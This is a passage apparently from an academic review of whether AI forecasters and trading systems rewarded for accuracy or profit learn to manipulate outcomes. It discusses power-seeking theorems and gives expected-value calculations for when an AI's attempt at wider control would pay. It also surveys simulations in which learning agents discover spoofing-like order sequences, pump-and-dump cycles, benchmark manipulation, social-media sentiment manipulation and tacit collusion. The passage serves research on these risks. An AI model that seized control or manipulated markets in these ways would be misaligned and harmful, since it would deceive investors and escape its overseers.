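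Selection among systems does not favour influence if developers compare them only on past events. Hudson's examples of selection include population-based training, in which developers train many versions at once and keep the most successful. But selection continues in the market after the developers have finished. Hall describes how capital flows to the traders with the best results until the others leave the market. A system that made money by manipulating prices would attract more capital in the same way, even if its investors did not know about the manipulation.

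Hudson's argument from generalisation already assumes that all the training data are historical, so the use of historical data does not answer the worry that the forecaster has learned to seek good scores by any means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such failures will be severe in advanced systems. Many known examples involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects systems with broader training to make fewer such mistakes. However, broader training helps only if some of the examples give the forecaster a chance to affect the outcome, and examples drawn from past events never do.

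Like gradient descent, other training methods can reward influence only if they use live results. We can say little else about them in advance.

A trading system trained on recorded prices also learns to behave as a price-taker, because those prices do not respond to its orders. Developers who want realistic training must add a model of price impact, and the system may then learn to exploit whatever that model allows. Continued training on live results would again reward the system for influencing the real market. Firms have a reason to train this way because, as Hall notes, it helps a system adapt when markets change.

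Hall's suggested remedies mainly concern a system's behaviour in use. Firms could train the system to respect the rules of its regulator or exchange, much as developers train language models to follow a written set of principles. They would then need to test whether it follows the rules for their own sake or only to avoid detection. He also recommends testing systems alongside other trading agents and in simulated crises, partly to find any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. Ordinary performance tests would miss the trader in the earlier example, who has no reason to misbehave until the price reaches $96.

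### Reach and cost

A system that can only place orders already has some ways to manipulate a market. Wellman (2016) ranks the conduct of trading agents by how aggressive it is. An agent may move the market to widen the price differences it profits from. More aggressive agents try to create new opportunities, for instance by inventing financial instruments or splitting up a market, and the most aggressive maliciously subvert markets.

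Wellman's example of moving the market is spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. One of his charts shows a trader doing this within about 0.6 seconds. The Future of Life Institute reports his concern that AI systems will learn to manipulate markets, and Goldstein (2026) describes simulated traders that have already learned to limit competition with each other. Spoofing requires only permission to place and cancel orders. A system would need much wider access to create a new financial instrument, which also requires customers and usually a regulator's approval.

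Even if an optimiser can take an action, the action must still be worth its cost. The $300 bribe described earlier gave a holder of 1,000 Yes contracts a net gain of $100. A 10% chance of a $2,000 fine would turn that gain into an expected loss of $100.

The trader could instead spend the $300 on research before buying anything. Suppose the research would reveal whether the true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, which are equally likely beforehand. The trader could then buy 1,000 contracts on the more likely side at $0.50 each and expect to gain $400 before costs, the same as with the bribe but without the risk of a fine.

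The comparison between research and influence may change as forecasters improve. Research can only uncover what can be known, and once other traders know it too, the price reflects it and trading on it earns nothing. The remaining uncertainty is in the event itself, and only influence can reduce that. In a market full of excellent forecasters, honest research therefore earns little, while secret interference can still be profitable. This supports the argument, particularly for capable systems. However, excellent forecasters would also be more likely to notice the interference before the trader had bought, which would remove the profit.

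### Is power useful for almost any goal?

The argument that local manipulation leads to control-seeking usually relies on the idea of instrumental convergence. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include survival and resources, and later writers added power. On this view, a market optimiser would seek money, information and influence because they help with almost any forecast or trade.

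Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2021, which Thorstad explains and then criticises. An agent moves between states, each of which gives it a fixed reward. It can enter a room that leads to several other states, or it can shut down permanently. If we shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, entering the room is the best choice in at least as many arrangements as shutting down, because the room gives access to more states where a large reward could be. In this sense, keeping options open is best for most goals.

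*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. The agent takes resources from a region it does not care about if they can do more for its goals elsewhere. A trading system that valued only its account balance would resemble this agent, because it would be indifferent to nearly everything else.

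*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general argument. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every certain outcome and every gamble that it could in the other, and more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the situation that gives it more power. It is almost certain to do so if the additional options widen its range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might.

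Most real choices, however, open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can reliably predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. In a version of his example with three possible outcomes, one choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 60% and leaves the others at 20% each.

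An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes prefers to rule out the bad one, because this raises its chance of being satisfied from 80% to 100%. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise the probability of that outcome from 50% to 60%. Which option counts as more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and relatively little about agents with many competitors, for whom seeking power is risky. A trader in a busy market is normally in the second group.

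Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* is more sceptical, arguing that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many aims, but earning it would take time that Gallow values more. To find out what a rational agent would pursue, Gallow models one with random desires. No possible world is more likely than another to satisfy those desires, and how much the agent wants one world doesn't indicate how much it wants another. This agent is equally likely to prefer either act in any single choice between two.

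Gallow does find three biases when there are more options or a series of choices. The agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep its current desires, and make choices that lead to further choices. None of these is a bias towards resources or power. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so a preference for further choices makes it more likely to risk its life.

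The bias towards leaving less to chance resembles the reward for predictability in an accuracy score, but it has a different cause. If an agent's desires are random, an act with one certain result is more likely than an uncertain act to be the best or worst available, because an uncertain act averages over good and bad results. The agent does not value certainty for its own sake, whereas a forecaster scored on accuracy gains from predictability itself. The case for expecting the forecaster to reduce uncertainty therefore does not depend on Gallow's model.

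Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney allows different choices to lead to the same outcome, while Gallow mostly treats the choice as part of the outcome, so an agent may have preferences about how it reaches a result. Tarsney's description would better fit a system whose preferences depended only on its score, because $1,000 from manipulation would be worth the same to it as $1,000 from a good forecast. Gallow's would fit a system whose preferences also depended on how it made the money.

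Thorstad's main objection is that even if power is useful for many goals and many agents seek some of it, they may not be willing to disempower humanity to get it. Most people want money but would not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which falls well short of showing that an agent would seek power over everyone.

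Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about behaviour by counting options. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep, the theorem's reasoning would imply that most goals favour going there. But if a sensible agent would see that these states are all much the same, their number is a poor guide to what it would do. Shuffling the rewards has a similar weakness, since designers do not choose an agent's goals that way.

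This last objection is strong against theorems that assume nothing about designers, but weaker for a market optimiser, whose designers may deliberately choose a score that leaves out every other value. A trading system built from a language model might still retain other values from its earlier training. As evidence that language models understand such values, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave moral reasons. But an answer in conversation is only weak evidence of what a model would do while trading.

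### How large a gamble each score rewards

We know what a market optimiser's score is, so we do not have to treat its goals as random. We can ask what chance of success an attempt at wider control would need in order to improve the expected score.

Hudson writes that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one", an extreme form of the danger from accuracy scores. But a Brier loss cannot fall below zero, which limits what a forecaster can gain from control. Suppose an honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.09 per event. Complete control would reduce this to zero. A failed attempt would cut off the forecaster's sources of information, so it would report 0.5 every time and its loss would be 0.25. The attempt improves the expected score only if its chance of success is above 64%. If the honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.01, the chance must be above 96%.

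A profit objective can make an attempt at control worthwhile even when the chance of success is much lower. Suppose a trader would end with $20,000 by trading honestly, $10 million after a successful attempt at control, and $2,000 after a failed one. If the objective is expected wealth, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 0.2%. If the objective is the expected logarithm of wealth, as for a Kelly bettor, the chance must be above 27%, because each further dollar adds less to the score.

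Designers can change this calculation by capping the score. If wealth above $50,000 did not count, the trader who maximises expected wealth would need a chance of success above about 38%, instead of 0.2%. The trader would still have an incentive to carry out a cheap local manipulation that raised the account from $20,000 to $21,000.

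## Simulations: learning systems rewarded for accuracy or for profit

A calculation can show that a forecaster or trader would gain from influence, but a learning system has to discover this by trial and error. Researchers have studied whether learning systems do so in simulated forecasting tasks and markets. They designed every simulation described here so that the system could influence its data, the price or other traders, and could improve its score by doing so. The results can therefore show that learning systems find such opportunities, but not how often the opportunities arise in real markets.

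### Selecting forecasters by accuracy

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems whose predictions change the data they will see later. For example, a system that predicts which news articles people will click can raise its accuracy by making better predictions or by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict.

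That incentive exists whatever the training method, but a learner may never act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner would not learn the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. They built two small tests of which training methods keep such incentives hidden.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round and is penalised by the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, so the learner can predict it with certainty. This exaggeration adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round.

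In the second test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating earns 1 more in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation resembles a trade that loses money now and makes later trades more profitable. Training used a discount factor of 0, which counts only the current round, so the learner should defect.

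Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the form of selection that Hudson mentions. At regular intervals, it replaced the lowest-scoring 20% of the learners with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, then made small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often exaggerated in the first test and cooperated in the second, even though the loss, the rewards and the discount factor were the same as before.

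One reason is that selection reflects longer-term effects of a learner's behavior than the training between selections does. Suppose selection happens every ten rounds and depends on the score in the tenth. A learner that has cooperated throughout scores 0 in that round, and one that has defected throughout scores −0.5. Selection copies the cooperator, although the learner's own training never gave it credit for cooperating.

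This cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that, in that case, a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to have higher current scores and selection favours them. A learner that switches to defecting scores 0.5 once, but if it keeps defecting it scores −0.5 from then on, and selection tends to remove it.

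Two further experiments separated these mechanisms. The first replaced population-based training with an outer reinforcement-learning method that maximised total reward over each interval. The learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. The second used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, with a discount factor of 0 and no selection. In 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point, the learner still settled on cooperating most of the time. Without that starting point, it always ended up defecting.

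Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then improves the score of the rival that arrives next instead of its own. This brought behaviour in both tests close to that of ordinary training. However, when there were only ten learners and selection followed every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

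The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommendation service, which had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. A small neural network learned to predict which article each reader would click. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 networks, with and without selection for accuracy every ten rounds, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

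Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and the readers' interests faster. After a few hundred rounds, the audience was usually almost all one type of reader. An accuracy score is higher when the audience is easy to predict, whichever type of reader that audience contains.

Some of this drift would have happened anyway, because every recommendation changed its reader. Selection increased the drift only among networks that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping made little difference. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the environment became so different that the best predictions for one audience were wrong for the next. A firm that rotated its trading systems among markets, so that none could profit from price changes it had caused, would have a similar problem, because a system suited to wheat may do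 badly in oil.

These tests support Hudson's point that selection among systems can restore an incentive that each system's own training leaves out. They also qualify the idea that shortening a system's planning horizon makes it safe. A discount factor of 0 does this only if no other part of the training process depends on longer-term results.

### Ordinary and zero-sum accuracy scores

Hudson tested his remedy, zero-sum scoring, by training small neural networks to give a principal conditional forecasts. The principal had eight possible actions, each of which could lead to any of eight outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities of the outcomes based on the action and eight background variables. The simulated principal had random preferences and was more likely to choose an action if the forecasts for it looked good.

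The networks learned from the log score, and the gradient included each forecast's effect on the principal's choice. Ordinary supervised training excludes that effect with a stop-gradient. The networks therefore had both the incentive and the means to steer the principal from the start.

Networks trained on the ordinary score became the most accurate about whichever action the principal chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. The networks had learned to steer the principal towards actions with predictable outcomes. This was self-reinforcing, because the worse a network's forecast for an action was, the more it gained by keeping the principal away from that action. Training also discouraged the network from correcting a forecast if the correction would make the principal more likely to choose that action.

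Hudson compared this with two versions of zero-sum scoring. In one, the rival forecaster was a fixed copy of the network that gave identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson produced two slightly different forecasts from the same network by randomly switching off some of its units. Under both, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action and about all the actions together, and the principal's results kept improving.

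A short calculation shows why even an identical rival removes the incentive. Suppose the principal takes action *a* with probability π*ₐ*, and the forecaster and the rival would then score *s*ₐ and *r*ₐ. The forecaster's expected payment is

Σ π*ₐ* (*s*ₐ − *r*ₐ).

A small change in the forecasts can affect this sum through the probabilities π*ₐ* or through the forecaster's own scores *s*ₐ. If the two forecasters agree, every difference *s*ₐ − *r*ₐ is zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by shifting the probabilities and can raise the payment only by forecasting more accurately.

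Hudson's second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer the principal. Leaving the principal's response out of the training calculation, which resembles training on historical data, reduced the steering. The identical rival had almost the same effect, as the formula implies. The two differing forecasts reduced the steering further and faster, and Hudson guesses that this was because they led the principal to try a wider range of actions.

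The main results also held under the Brier score and when the networks were first trained on historical data. After that training, the networks still learned to steer once their forecasts affected the principal's choice.

The success of the differing forecasts is encouraging, because Hudson's theorem covers only forecasters who all know the true probabilities. But both forecasts came from one network with the same information, so they give little indication of what would happen if the rivals had different information or if one had secretly interfered with the event.

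### Profit from orders alone

Simulations of market manipulation differ in how much of the scheme the designers supply. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe two earlier examples. In 2016, Enrique Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave a learning agent ready-made honest and manipulative actions, so all it learned was when each was profitable. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies strategies and keeps the best, in a market that included trend-followers. The algorithm found the "pump and dump" strategy of pushing a price up and then selling to traders who follow the rise.

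Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent traded in the market model described earlier, in which many small orders can move the price further than one large order of the same total size. They made this effect extreme by giving an order ten times as large only 26% more permanent impact. They built neither manipulative actions nor trend-followers into the simulation.

The agent traded a single asset for 21 steps. At each step it saw its position, the step number and the price, and decided how much to buy or sell. It had to finish with no position, so any expected profit had to come from its own effect on the price. After 500 practice episodes, it had learned to buy for the first 20 steps and sell everything on the last step.

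Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 new episodes at each of three levels of volatility (the typical size of the random price change at each step). They compared it with a conventional method that used the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate its parameters from 500 or 5,000 sample trades. The table gives the average profit per episode.

| Volatility | Learning agent | Conventional method, 500 samples | Conventional method, 5,000 samples |
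|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |
| 0.003 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |

The agent's profit was statistically distinguishable from zero at the two lower volatility levels but not at the highest. At the highest level, 0.0168, the standard deviation of its profit was about 40 times the average. If the true average were 0.0011, a test would need about 12,000 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market made no detectable profit at that level in 1,000 episodes.

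The highest volatility level is also the most realistic, since Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it from that of Microsoft shares. The agent succeeded only when prices were between a sixth and an eighth as volatile. A trader who could repeat the scheme thousands of times might still profit in the more volatile market, but other traders would have just as many chances to notice the pattern.

The training reward complicates the finding. At each step, it was the price times the amount bought, minus the cost of temporary impact, so purchases counted as gains even though buying uses up cash. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, making the reward equal to the cash each order brought in, the agent learned to sell first and buy back at the end. In this model, that has the same expected profit as the mirror-image scheme of buying first and selling at the end.

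Both rewards therefore gave the agent an immediate reason to place a run of orders in one direction, and the rule that it must end with no position forced it to offset those orders later. The agent still had to learn how large its orders should be, because the cost of temporary impact rises with the square of an order's size. The result is stronger evidence that a learning agent can tune a manipulation than that it would invent one.

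In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) found repeated manipulation over a much longer horizon. One large trader shared a market with 20,000 small investors, who tended to buy after the price rose. The large trader's reward was the return on its whole portfolio after 2,000 trading days. It could buy and sell at the same time, which pushed the price up without changing its position.

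The trader learned to accumulate shares, push the price up, sell gradually, and wait for the price to return to normal. Each cycle lasted about 222 days, and the trader completed 8 to 11 of them. Its average return over 20 test runs was 37.7%. Some of the training included a bonus for completing cycles, but the cycles also appeared when Zhou and colleagues retrained the trader on the final return alone.

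In this market, price impact grows with the square root of an order's size. Zhou and colleagues argue that the cycles depend on this and vanish if impact is linear. That agrees with the theory of round trips, but the evidence comes from simplified equations with a fixed trading rule, not from a trader retrained under linear impact. In the same equations, a trader with too little capital cannot sustain cycles either, yet traders with that little capital still learned to make money in the full simulation. So the fact that the cycles vanish does not show that manipulation would be unprofitable under linear impact.

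### Adding an outside stake or a public voice

A trader with a stake outside the market has a more direct reason to move a price. Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman (2023) simulated such a trader in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*. The trader's outside holdings paid according to a benchmark, a reference price calculated from the market's own transactions. Using deep reinforcement learning, the trader learned to give up some trading profit to move the benchmark, and gained more on its outside holdings than it gave up. Kumar and Seppi analysed the same scheme for cash-settled futures. Training rewards this scheme only if the reward includes profit from both the market and the outside holdings.

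Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, compared a trader that could only place orders with the same trader when it could also post on social media, without changing its stake. The simulated exchange replayed real Nasdaq orders from five days for eight companies and one index fund.

The trader chose how much to buy or sell about every 30 seconds, and could hold at most 1,000 shares, long or short. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action. The discount factor was 0.99 per action, so a gain half an hour away counted a little over half as much as an immediate one.

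In the version with posts, the trader also chose a number between −1 and 1 to set the mood of its next post. Llama 3.2, a small language model, wrote the post. A second trader classified the mood of a sample of recent posts, then bought if the mood was positive and sold if it was negative. The first trader had no information about what either of its actions meant.

The first trader made an average profit of $533 without posts and $803 with them, about 50% more. Byrd concludes that the trader had learned to use the posts to move prices in its favour.

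The difference could be due to chance, however, because profits varied so much. On Apple shares, for example, the average profit with posts was $893 and the standard deviation was $1,664. Byrd ran 180 trials of each version. If those trials were independent and evenly divided among the nine stocks, the standard error of the $270 difference would be about $200. Average profit was lower with posts on two of the nine stocks, Google and Palantir.

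The comparison also used the hour of data the trader had trained on. When Byrd tested the first trader alone, it made more than $500 on average in its training hour but only about $20 in a later half-hour. Little of what it learned about the training hour was useful later, and its skill at posting may not carry over any better.

The source of the extra money is also unclear. The second trader's average loss grew only from $17.30 to $19.75. If the posts did increase the first trader's profit, almost all of the gain must have come from the replayed historical orders. Those orders could not react to prices that the posts had changed, although the people who placed them could have. The second trader followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to disregard the posts. Byrd suggests replacing this rule-based trader with one that learns when social media is worth following.

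### Profit over repeated play

The simulations so far had a single manipulator. When several traders learn at once, each can also influence how the others trade later.

Kyle's model shows why this could be valuable. In the earlier example, a share was worth $10 more than its price, each share bought raised the price by $0.50, and a lone insider expected to make $50 by buying 10 shares. Two competing insiders would each buy about 6.7 shares and expect to make $22.22. If both bought only 5 shares, they would make $25 each. But either could make $28.13 by buying 7.5 shares while the other bought 5.

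The restraint can be worthwhile for insiders who value future profits enough. Suppose the same opportunity comes up in every period, and any breach leads both insiders to compete from then on. An insider who breaches gains $3.13 once and loses $2.78 in every later period, so a breach is unprofitable if the discount factor is above about 0.53. An insider who counted only the current period would always breach. This example assumes that each insider can see the other's orders, but in a real market they see only the price, which noise traders also move.

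In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether simple learning systems would reach such restraint without communicating. Their main simulations had two traders using Q-learning, with trading profit as the reward and a discount factor of 0.95. Each trader saw the asset's true value before trading, chose among 15 order sizes, and remembered only the previous period's price and value.

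The market also contained noise traders, a dealer, and a group of investors who bought less as the price rose and ignored anything it might reveal about the asset's value. The dealer used past data to estimate how much information the orders carried, and set prices accordingly. These prices adapted to the traders' behavior, unlike the replayed orders in Byrd's simulation.

Dou and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (perfect cooperation). Average profit was well above 0 at every level of noise they tested. The traders reached this result in two ways.

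When noise was low and there were many price-only investors, the traders learned a price-trigger strategy. They held back while the price stayed near the level that mutual restraint would produce, and traded aggressively if it moved far away. A large move usually meant that the other trader had bought or sold too much, so the aggressive response worked as a punishment. More noise made the price a poorer guide to the other trader's behaviour, and profits fell. A higher discount factor raised profits, as the theory predicts.

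When noise was high or there were few price-only investors, the traders did not learn to punish each other, but they still placed orders that were too small. If a trader tries a large order and the noise traders push the price against it, the loss gives that order a low estimated value. The trader then rarely tries it again and never discovers that the loss was bad luck. But if the first result is unusually good, the trader repeats the order, and the estimate falls back towards the true average. Large orders have the most variable results, so the traders wrongly discard them most often. Greater noise strengthens this bias and so increases profits, while patience has little effect.

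Profits were therefore high when noise was very low or very high, and lower in between. The price-only investors bore most of the cost under the first mechanism, and the noise traders did under the second. In both cases the price reflected the asset's value less accurately.

Only the price-trigger strategy is a response to an incentive to influence others. Under the second mechanism, either trader could earn more by placing larger orders but has not learned this. A better learner might therefore place larger orders. Dou and colleagues accept that more advanced algorithms could disrupt this kind of collusion, but doubt that firms would adopt them, because rivals would do the same until nobody made much profit. That argument assumes that firms already give up individual gains to protect their shared profits, which is the behavior it is meant to explain. A firm that upgraded first would profit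 until the others caught up, just as the insider who buys 7.5 shares profits until the other responds.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", arguing that it normally means a secret agreement and that Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract. Dou and colleagues apply the word to profits above the competitive level, however the traders reach them. The distinction matters in law because competition authorities usually look for communication or an agreement, but it makes no difference to the investors on the other side of the trades.

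Slow learning is a more serious limit. The traders needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one trade per second, nonstop, that would take between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. Firms could do much of this training in simulation, but the traders would then learn habits suited to simulated rivals. Dou and colleagues also gave all the traders the same algorithm and settings. They say this helps collusion but is not essential to it, and that real firms may end up with similar systems by building on the same underlying models.

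In a follow-up study, the same three researchers replaced these reactive traders with ones that plan. Goldstein reports that the planning traders learned to coordinate on whole price paths. They bought aggressively at the same time, creating a bubble, and then sold together, causing a crash-like fall. They profited by moving the price, unlike the earlier traders, which had profited by keeping their orders small so that the price moved less.

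## Experiments: people and language models paid for forecasts or for profits

A simulated learner starts with no habits, so its behaviour comes from its reward and its training method. People and language models already have habits and beliefs, so an experiment that pays them or gives them a goal tests both what the score rewards and how they respond to it.

### The same market with different pay

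Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2017), in *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments*, made the closest direct comparison of pay for accuracy and pay for profit. They divided 144 people in Amsterdam into 24 markets of six, each lasting 50 rounds. The asset paid a dividend of 3.3 per round and a safe bond paid 5% interest, so the asset was worth 3.3/0.05 = 66 throughout. Participants knew the dividend and the interest rate but had to work out the value.

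Eight markets used each of three tasks:

- Some participants only forecast the next price. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, the reward fell with the squared error, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing. A computer turned each forecast into an order.
- Others only traded. Each round they chose a position between −5 and 5 units and earned points for its profit one round later, minus a charge for risk.
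- The rest did both, and a coin toss at the end decided which task counted.

In the forecasting markets, the next price was

66 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 66) + a small random shock.

An average forecast of 87 therefore produced a price of about 86, so shared forecasts nearly came true. In the other markets, the next price was

current price + (20/21) × (sum of the six positions) + a small random shock.

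Bao and colleagues chose these equations so that fully rational price-takers would keep the price near 66 under all three tasks. With real participants, the price was on average 9.5% away from 66 when they only forecast, 24.7% away when they only traded, and 36.0% away when they did both. In six of the eight trading-only markets, the price strayed further from 66 than in any forecasting-only market. The evidence that doing both was worse than trading alone is weaker, because it depends on one market where the price reached 225. Without that market, the average for participants who did both falls to about 24%.

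Participants in all three groups tended to follow price trends. Those who only forecast were more cautious, giving some weight to their own previous forecast as well as to the latest price. Most of those who both forecast and traded did not choose the position that was best given their own forecasts.

These figures measure how unstable a market becomes when people pursue a given objective. They do not show that anyone tried to manipulate the market, because a person who expects the price to rise and a person who wants to push it up place the same order.

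However, the payoffs created different incentives to influence the price. In the forecasting markets, the random shock was equally large at every price, so an accurate forecaster had nothing to gain from moving the price. In the trading markets, traders could earn more by moving the price together. If all six bought one unit at a price of 66, the price would rise by about 5.7, and each would earn about 909 points instead of the 800 for doing nothing. Each would also earn about 909 points if all six sold one unit.

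A lone trader also gained from their own price impact. Suppose the other traders' orders would produce a return of 6 per unit. A price-taker would buy one unit, but a trader who allowed for the effect of their own order on the next price would buy about 1.5. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are equivalent only for price-takers, so some of the extra instability might reflect traders deliberately moving the price. But participants could not see one another's orders and did not know the price equation, so trend-following is the simpler explanation.

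### Paying people to manipulate

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders to push the price, so their motive was not in doubt. Those traders made biased offers, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market price remained as accurate as before.

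In a follow-up experiment, *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from market prices alone, and gave some of the traders a stake in those forecasts. These traders tried to move prices, but the outsiders' forecasts were no less accurate as a result.

Both experiments show that paying people can lead them to attempt manipulation, and that the attempt can fail. This fits the theory that manipulation has little effect when other traders allow for it. Traders outside the laboratory may have less reason to expect manipulation, which could help explain why Rasooly and Rozzi's trades on Manifold had lasting effects.

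Failed manipulation can still do harm if it makes people distrust the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied managers who could use a market to choose a policy. When the market contained manipulators, managers made too little use of the information in its prices. Suspecting manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated the market.

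### Language models paid only for accuracy

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated an older forecasting experiment with language models in place of people. Six agents forecast an asset's price over 50 periods, and their forecasts for the next period set the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The average dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. This is also the fixed point, the only constant forecast that comes true. The agents' instructions were to maximise their earnings, which depended on the squared error of their forecasts through the same formula that Bao and colleagues used. The agents could not trade, so a price rise did not in itself earn them anything.

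Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods. In the original experiment, human forecasters produced bubbles in five of six markets. The price in that design depends on forecasts made two steps ahead, which may explain why paying people for accuracy led to much larger bubbles there than in Bao and colleagues' markets.

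The 15 models behaved in very different ways when all six agents in a market used the same one:

- OpenAI's o3-mini and o3, OLMO-Think from the research institute Ai2, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in every run. Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its runs.
- GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash kept the price at or very near 60.
- The other seven formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of their agents made biased forecasts.

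Saxena and colleagues attribute the bubbles to models that could project an accelerating rise and would forecast very high prices, but were not capable enough to work out the value of 60. In support of this, Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when they switched off its reasoning, and encouraging agents to use non-linear projections also affected whether bubbles formed. The model o3 complicates this explanation because it could identify the original experiment and its main result when asked, so its bubble forecast may partly reflect that result.

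The accuracy score did not reward these bubbles. Every agent could have earned the maximum of 1,300 points per period if the price had stayed at 60. In markets of five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model, the Qwen agents averaged only about 390 to 405 points. As in the human markets, the instability came from poor forecasting, and nothing suggests that the agents had found a profitable way to influence the price.

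A better forecaster could still make the bubble worse. When Gemini-3-Flash joined five Qwen3-14B agents, it began by forecasting 60, then predicted the others' forecasts and followed the trend. It averaged 535.5 points, while the Qwen agents in the same markets averaged 387.9. Bubbles in these markets rose and burst faster than in markets with six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously. It earned 320.1 points and made bubbles rise more slowly.

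Gemini-3-Flash was paid for predicting the price, whatever the price was, so a forecast of 60 earned nothing while the others were driving the price up. Its own forecast made up a sixth of the average, so when it joined the others in forecasting high prices, it also pushed the price up. This influence was a by-product, as price impact is for Kyle's insider. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which was not in its instructions, so it may also have had an unfair advantage.

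Markets that mixed six different models were harder to predict. Bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models formed them on their own.

### Language models told to make a profit

Bao and colleagues' human traders produced less stable prices than their forecasters, but this ranking does not hold across the language-model experiments. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) told 20 copies of a model to trade an asset worth 14 and maximise their individual profits over 30 periods. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the price was typically within 1 unit of 14, whereas the average price in 19 human markets was typically about 21 units away. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and GPT-3.5 produced a steadily rising price.

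These profit-seekers were steadier than several of Saxena and colleagues' forecasters, but the two markets differed in their models and rules as well as in the traders' objective. Henning and colleagues bought back every share for 14 at the end, which gave traders an obvious reason to sell above that price.

Traders that keep a price close to an asset's value may stop doing so if they lose trust in their information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which orders moved the price and traders saw an estimate of the asset's true value. Replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to that value. The researchers then gave every model commentary claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Someone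 who had shorted the asset could profit from writing such commentary.

#### Changing the horizon

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning in Kyle's market and in a game where two firms set prices. They kept the profit objective fixed and varied how much future profits counted in training, comparing discount factors of 0 and 0.9.

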